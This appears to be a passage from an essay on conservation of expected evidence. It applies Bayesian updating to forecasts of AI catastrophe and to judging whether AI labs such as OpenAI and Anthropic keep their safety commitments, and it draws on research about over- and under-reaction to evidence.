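Treating all six acts as independent would cut the person's confidence in the cynical model to about 8%, which is far too low. The five acts from the second half of the year had common causes, including a run of alarming incidents and growing public pressure. A lab that had decided to look responsible that autumn would probably have done several of them at once. The table also leaves out everything the labs did that supports the cynical model.

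### The race went on

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki published his warning. On the day of the warning, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Two days later, it announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved a famous mathematical problem. That same day, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, said he was leaving because both companies were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed about the danger but believed Anthropic was trying its best. Ruthenis had predicted that people who couldn't accept a lab's reasons would leave. But a few such people would probably leave a more careful lab too.

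Calling for a slowdown while releasing new models is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems, because someone who sincerely believes that a pause by one company would achieve nothing would also ask for rules that bind everyone and keep releasing models until those rules exist. The US government has offered little hope of such rules. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America can't pause because China won't.

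The lobbying Bores described is harder to excuse. A law also applies to a lab's rivals, so a lab that wants everyone to be more careful can support one without falling behind. OpenAI could say that a particular bill was badly written, but if it opposed most such bills, the cynical model would explain its conduct much better.

The forecaster might decide that the five later acts together favour the kinder model by three to one, and that Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon favours it by six to one. They might also decide that Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause favours the cynical model by 1.9 to one, and that the continued releases and lobbying favour it by two to one. Their confidence in the cynical model then falls from 80% to 46% over the year. If they instead read the refusal as a bid for power, which favours the kinder model by only 1.5 to one, they end the year at 77%. Two people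 can therefore end up 31 points apart because they disagree about Anthropic's motive for refusing, even if they agree about everything else that happened in 2026.

The catastrophe forecast should move less. The forecaster at 45% was imagining a six-month delay, but OpenAI released a new model about a month after the date it had planned for the shelved one. If the forecaster thought such a short delay was 60% likely in a mild race and 40% likely in a severe one, their forecast falls to 42%. It would have risen to 48% if OpenAI had released the shelved model anyway.

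### "Tally only how things end up"

Yudkowsky would give much of this no weight yet, since he wanted people who judged his cynicism to "tally only how things end up".

He is right that a promise is weak evidence until someone makes a sacrifice to keep it. A lab with hollow commitments is almost as likely to announce an impressive policy as a lab with binding ones. If the chances are 90% for the hollow lab and 95% for the binding one, the announcement moves someone who was 80% sure that a lab's commitments are hollow only to 79%. Keeping one promise that requires a sacrifice has a far larger effect, which in the earlier calculation raised the chance that the lab would keep the next one from 14% to 37%. Mowshowitz, who had harshly criticized the broken promise, made a similar distinction. He gave Anthropic credit for standing up to the Pentagon, and saw more hope in a lab that takes a stand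 now than in one that says it will take a stand later.

But a lab never finishes keeping an open-ended promise, so the tally would never count one as kept. If one lab kept five of ten such promises and another broke all ten, the tally would show only failures for both. It could also leave out the Pentagon dispute indefinitely, since Anthropic might still give in later.

In a comment under Ruthenis's post, Yudkowsky suggested a better time to judge when he wrote that companies go back on their expensive promises "as soon as the bill comes due". For Anthropic, that time came on 27 February 2026, and it had already refused to give way. People can count that refusal as evidence now, and if the company yields later, they can count that too.

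Carlsmith complained that some worriers want to have things both ways, but he conceded that some dangers give little warning. He called these "King Lear problems", after the king whose daughters flattered him until he had handed over his kingdom. A lab might likewise behave well until it had an AI so powerful that nobody could make the lab keep its promises.

Someone who fears this can reasonably say that they learn almost nothing from good conduct today. But if good conduct wouldn't change their belief at all, conservation of expected evidence requires that bad conduct wouldn't change it either. They can't dismiss the evaluators and the shelved model as a show and also treat the abandoned promise as strong evidence.

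Mowshowitz promised to admit error if Anthropic makes a long and costly pause, and he asked readers to remind him if necessary. Neither of the year's two most costly acts meets his condition, because it was OpenAI that shelved the model, and Anthropic kept building new ones throughout its dispute.

His test is honest but very demanding, so people will rarely learn much from it. Suppose such a pause has a 2% chance in a given year on the cynical model and 15% on the kinder one. Someone who is 80% confident in the cynical model should drop to 35% after a pause, but rise only to 82% after a year without one. He deserves little credit for each year that passes without a pause, and anyone who waits for one will ignore many smaller pieces of evidence in the meantime.

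### Optimists who explain away broken promises

The same rule applies to people who trust the labs. Suppose an optimist is 80% sure that a lab's commitments are binding. Assume that a lab with binding commitments keeps half of those that are hard to keep, and a lab with hollow commitments keeps 5% of them. The optimist should fall to 68% after the lab drops one such commitment, 53% after a second and 37% after a third. Each time, someone will offer a plausible explanation, such as design flaws in the old policy, a change in politics or a rival that was too close. An optimist who accepts every explanation and stays at 80% is crediting the lab with good character when it keeps a promise and good judgement when it breaks one, much as the witch-trial judges von Spee described found guilt in both a good life and a bad one.

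Some optimists defend racing itself. After Anthropic changed its policy, the researcher davidad argued that racing was the right move in 2026, for most people's prospects as well as for profit. Someone who believes that should count a delay as bad news, so they can't also cite the shelved model as a reason to feel safer.

An optimist who accepts even a good explanation for a dropped promise should expect less of the lab's next one. If they decide that even a sincere lab would drop 80% of its expensive promises in the present political climate, then a dropped promise is hardly any evidence of insincerity, and their trust falls only from 80% to 77%. But a sincere lab would then keep just one expensive promise in five, so the optimist should give the lab's next expensive promise a 17% chance, where they would have given it 41% without the explanation. That is not far above the 10% that the sceptic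 gave it after the first one failed.

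## Do real forecasters follow the rule, and does it bind them?

Unlike the imaginary forecaster, real forecasters probably don't always update by exactly the right amount. Errors are hard to detect because nobody knows how far a given piece of news about AI should have moved them. Two economists devised a test that doesn't require knowing this.

### The movement test

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of squared changes in the forecast, as in Kwa's argument for frequent small updates. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current forecast. It peaks at 0.25 when the forecast is 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%. Over any period, a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their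 minds should, on average, be becoming more certain.

For a single change from p to q, a little algebra gives:

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster knows p before the news arrives, and q equals p on average by conservation of expected evidence, so the right-hand side is zero on average.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. You start 25% sure of getting two heads, so your uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, you drop to 0%, and your movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, you rise to 50% and then go to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as your initial uncertainty.

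Suppose someone's catastrophe forecast goes from 37% to 52% in five steps of three points. The movement is 5 × 0.03², or 0.0045. Uncertainty should have fallen by about as much, but it has risen from 0.233 to 0.250, so this person is less sure of the answer than before.

Yet a rational forecaster could easily follow this path. If each step had a 90% chance of raising the forecast three points and a 10% chance of lowering it 27, five rises in a row would be 59% likely. The falls that didn't happen would have balanced the result, since a drop from 37% to 10%, for example, lowers uncertainty by 0.143 with a movement of only 0.073.

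Augenblick and Rabin show that violent swings in a single person's beliefs can be enough to prove them irrational, but a path of very small steps never can. A rational person who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in belief, above 2.69. Seventeen moves between 30% and 70% would exceed that.

The test is much more powerful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to volunteers' forecasts of world events from 2011 to 2014, to a formula's estimates of each baseball team's chance of winning as the game goes on, and to prices on a sports betting market.

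| Forecasts | Events | Movement compared with the fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers | 291 | 20% too high |
| Baseball formula | 11,753 | 7% too low |
| Betting market | 286,257 | 5% too high, or 1% without very small bets |

About 64% of the volunteers moved their forecasts too much. This seems to be a personal habit, since those who did it in the first half of a year tended to do it again in the second. Careless answers can also create excess movement, but they would explain all of it only if forecasts near 50% had a typical error of about 13 points.

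These figures include the final jump to 0% or 100% when the outcome became known. Without that jump, the volunteers' movement was 32% too high. The 32% figure is the closer comparison for catastrophe forecasts, which have not had their final jump.

Nobody seems to have published a movement test of catastrophe forecasts. Such a test would be difficult because few people record their forecasts regularly, and those who do are all watching the same labs. If a thousand forecasts rise together after the same announcement, they provide little more evidence than one path. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. Reaching that total would take 667 paths like the one from 37% to 52%, preferably on separate questions.

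The test also works only on probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, such as forecasts of next year's inflation, could be rational if the range of possible values is wide enough. The same is true of forecast dates, so the swings of several years in Metaculus's date for general AI don't by themselves show that its forecasters were irrational.

### Overreacting to weak evidence

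An expected race is weak evidence about catastrophe, and people tend to overreact to weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed this overreaction with two decks of cards. The green deck held more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck held the reverse. Each of 500 people saw one card and estimated the probability that it came from each deck.

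Almost everyone updated in the right direction. They updated too little when the decks were very different, which made the card strong evidence, and too much when the decks were nearly alike. They treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. Augenblick and colleagues think this happens because people usually know which way to update but only roughly how far, so they guess something in the middle.

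The same pattern appeared outside the card game. Basketball fans who estimated a team's chances of winning overreacted to baskets early in a game and underreacted to baskets near the end. Prices in betting and financial markets also moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near.

In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023) fitted a curve to the card results. With the strength of evidence defined as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the strength people perceived was the true strength raised to the power 0.76, then multiplied by 0.88. On this curve, people overestimate likelihood ratios below about 1.8 and underestimate those above.

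Suppose the forecaster at 37% reads news about AI in this way. The race has a likelihood ratio of about 1.14, but they treat it as 1.20 and rise to 41.4%, slightly above the ceiling of 41.1%, instead of 40%. If the labs had held back, the forecaster would have fallen only to 13.8% instead of 10%. The probability-weighted average of the two results is 38.6%, which is above the 37% they started with. Their forecast will therefore tend to rise over time, because they overreact to the expected race and underreact to surprising restraint.

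The card results may not carry over exactly to AI. When people in the experiment saw several signals, they also gave too little weight to how many there were, which might offset some of the exaggeration over a long run of news.

The error may also depend on the question. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave people the same information for two tasks. Participants reacted too little when working out a hidden fact and too much when revising a forecast. After a lab drops a promise, readers may therefore update too little on the hidden fact of whether its commitments are hollow, and too much on their forecast of a catastrophe.

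### Do good forecasters make small updates?

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people from the tournament that supplied Augenblick and Rabin's volunteers. They measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, using a score on which 0 is perfect and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. People who made small, frequent changes averaged 0.29, compared with 0.43 for people who made large, infrequent ones. A typical change was 20 percentage points, but superforecasters updated more often and by 11 points on average.

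The people who made small changes did well mostly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction, so their success doesn't mean that people should shrink their updates. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every change 30% smaller, the final forecasts were up to 4% less accurate. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%.

By the movement test, most of these forecasters moved too much, yet 65% of them would have ended up more accurate if they had moved further. Both can be true if their first forecasts were wrong. Someone who starts at 5% when the evidence supports 30% will have to make large updates later, and may still stop too soon. The way to fix this is to make a better first forecast rather than to react less to news.

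Atanasov and colleagues also found that people who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than others. Someone who answers every headline about AI with an unchanged 37% has more in common with this group than with careful forecasters who make small updates, though they may be mistaken for one.

The tournament may be a poor guide to AI because about 73% of its questions asked about an event that didn't happen by the deadline. On the remaining questions, the link between small changes to a forecast and accuracy was too weak to rule out chance. In many questions about AI, the event did happen, often sooner than forecasters expected, as Todd found.

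### Thoughts that arrive late

Conservation of expected evidence describes a reasoner who has thought of every possibility and worked out every consequence. Nobody has done this for AI.

Suppose the labs are racing and the forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, having considered only disasters that follow from skipped safety tests. They then realise that a racing lab might hand its research to AI systems that nobody has time to check. They think this would cause a catastrophe in a tenth of the futures they had counted as safe. Their forecast should rise to 46%, although nothing new has happened. The rule didn't limit this rise, because the forecaster had left this possibility out of the average that gave 40%.

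Forecasters can set aside some probability for dangers and safeguards they haven't thought of. If they expect discovering these to raise their forecast on average, they should raise it now.

A similar difficulty arises when people realize only later what a known fact implies. The philosopher Clark Glymour called this the problem of old evidence in 1980. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein found that his new theory of gravity gave the right figure, and physicists took this as strong support for it. But they were already certain about the orbit. If P(E) is 1, Bayes' theorem leaves every prior unchanged, so by the theorem the orbit could not have supported Einstein's theory.

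A common reply is that physicists already knew the orbit and learned the result of the calculation. Imagine a physicist who thought the theory 20% likely before anyone had done the calculation. If the theory was true, its prediction had to match the observed orbit, and if it was false, there was a 5% chance of a match. A match was therefore 24% likely and would raise the physicist's confidence in the theory to 83%, while a mismatch would lower it to zero. These two confidence levels average 20% when weighted by their chances, so the rule can cover a calculation if the person knows it hasn't been done yet.

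Someone may have known for years that the labs are racing but only now work out how the race affects safety testing. That conclusion can justify a large change in their forecast, even though the race is old evidence.

A LessWrong writer describes something similar in *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"*. They changed their mind after learning more about a subject, then realised that almost any specific fact would have moved them the same way. They noticed that this seems to violate conservation of expected evidence. It does if the facts themselves caused the change, but more probably, looking at any detail made the writer think properly about a question they had considered only in the abstract.

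### Doing without certainty

People often change their minds without learning any definite fact. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the example of looking at a cloth by candlelight. You may come away 70% sure that it is green, without being certain of anything you could put into Bayes' theorem. Evidence about a race between labs is often like this, since outsiders have to guess at the labs' motives.

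Jeffrey proposed a formula for updating on uncertain evidence. Suppose a month of news makes the forecaster 97% sure of a race instead of 90%, but doesn't change the forecasts of 40% if there is a race and 10% if there isn't. The new overall forecast is 0.97 × 40% + 0.03 × 10%, or 39.1%. The update is smaller than it would be if the forecaster were certain of the race.

His wider view, radical probabilism, allows people to change their probabilities through experience or reflection without using this formula, but conservation of expected evidence still applies. Suppose you put the probability of a catastrophe at 40%, trust your future judgement, and expect to be at 45% on average next month. Today you would sell a ticket for £40 that pays £100 after a catastrophe, but you would expect to pay £45 to buy it back next month. You can foresee this £5 average loss whatever method you use to change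 your mind. So even someone who rejects Bayes' theorem can't plan to become more worried on average.

The argument fails if you don't trust your future judgement, for example because you will have forgotten something. Forgetting can also distort a forecast more than exaggerating the news does. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who received 20 signals, each right 75% of the time. The beliefs of those who gave each new signal a quarter too much weight moved 27% more than they should have, compared with 144% more for those who gave their existing belief a quarter too little weight. Someone who follows the labs every day but half forgets last year's news will keep being surprised by things they already knew.

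### When the opposite evidence can't appear

People can also apply the rule too strictly, by dismissing any test that can only give one answer. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, gives a counterexample. Demski sometimes looks around, asks whether this is a dream, and concludes that it isn't. The check almost never reveals a dream, because Demski doesn't think to do it properly while dreaming. It is still a good check, because Demski completes it only when awake.

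The absence of news can be evidence that lowers a forecast. Suppose the forecaster is at 45%, with mild and severe races equally likely. In a given month, the chance that an employee leaks proof of skipped safety tests is 5% in a severe race and 1% in a mild one. A leak could never prove that a lab ran every test, but a month without a leak should still lower the forecast to 44.7%, while a leak would raise it to 55%. The forecaster can therefore say what would have lowered their forecast, as long as they do lower it a little in months without a leak.

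Demski also stopped ignoring arguments from people who had chosen their conclusion in advance. It is better to estimate how convincing a case such a person would probably make, then update on the difference between that and the case they actually make. If a determined critic of the labs spends a year looking for scandals and finds only trivial ones, readers should become less worried, even though every item on the critic's list is bad news.

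### Head and gut

A person can accept a forecast without it feeling real. Carlsmith first heard about the dangers of AI in 2013 and soon found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but he couldn't picture the disaster. Someone at his office suggested "whirling knives" when he asked how to imagine AI killing everyone.

For years he treated his lack of fear as a reason for doubt, because feelings can be more reliable than arguments. He trusted it less after considering other cases. Young men who go to war may say they expect to see friends die and still be unprepared when it happens. Most people don't feel they are going to die, but that is little evidence that they won't.

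Carlsmith dreamed that he was at the launch of a new AI system, which wrote each guest a message that no familiar machine could have written. In the dream he thought, "it's just like they said". He had the same feeling in early 2023, when Google and Microsoft began to talk openly about a race. But he had been one of the people saying it, so he suspected that his growing worry came more from a mistake in his earlier thinking than from new evidence.

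Whether such a jolt corrects an old error or adds a new one depends on how the person reached their earlier number. Suppose two people both jump to 50% when the race begins. The first had carefully worked out 37% from the usual figures and can find nothing wrong with them. This person should be at 40%, so the jolt added an error of ten points. The second had said 20% because nothing felt dangerous, without asking what a race would do. If this person thinks it through and also arrives at 40%, then 20 points of the jump corrected an old error and the other ten added a new one.

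A calm gut reaction is no more reliable. Carlsmith noticed that people sometimes react surprisingly little when AI does something they had expected to find frightening. Their surroundings haven't changed, so it is hard to believe that this is the event they feared.

### Which departures excuse a large update?

Forecasters can be justified in changing an estimate a lot after an expected event if they notice a danger they had missed, draw a conclusion late or realize that their earlier estimate was careless. In all three cases they could have made the same change the day before, for the same reason. Someone who moves from 40% to 60% can therefore check whether their argument would have been just as good before the race began. If so, they can accept it and admit that the earlier figure was wrong. If they find it persuasive only when the news is fresh, they should go back to 40%.

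Forgetting is a weaker excuse for departing from the rule. A forecaster who finds an old note that supports 40% can return to 40%, but the shock of rediscovering it is no reason to go higher. Being frightened by a picture or exaggerating weak evidence is no excuse at all, however common these reactions are.

Even the good excuses become suspicious if they always move the forecast in the same direction. Someone whose last five new thoughts about the race were all dangers can probably foresee that the sixth will be too. They should either raise their forecast now or ask why they never think of safeguards. The forecaster who raised their forecast to 46% after noticing the danger of unchecked AI research could spend as long looking for safeguards. Finding one that would prevent a fifth of the catastrophes would bring the forecast back to about 37%.
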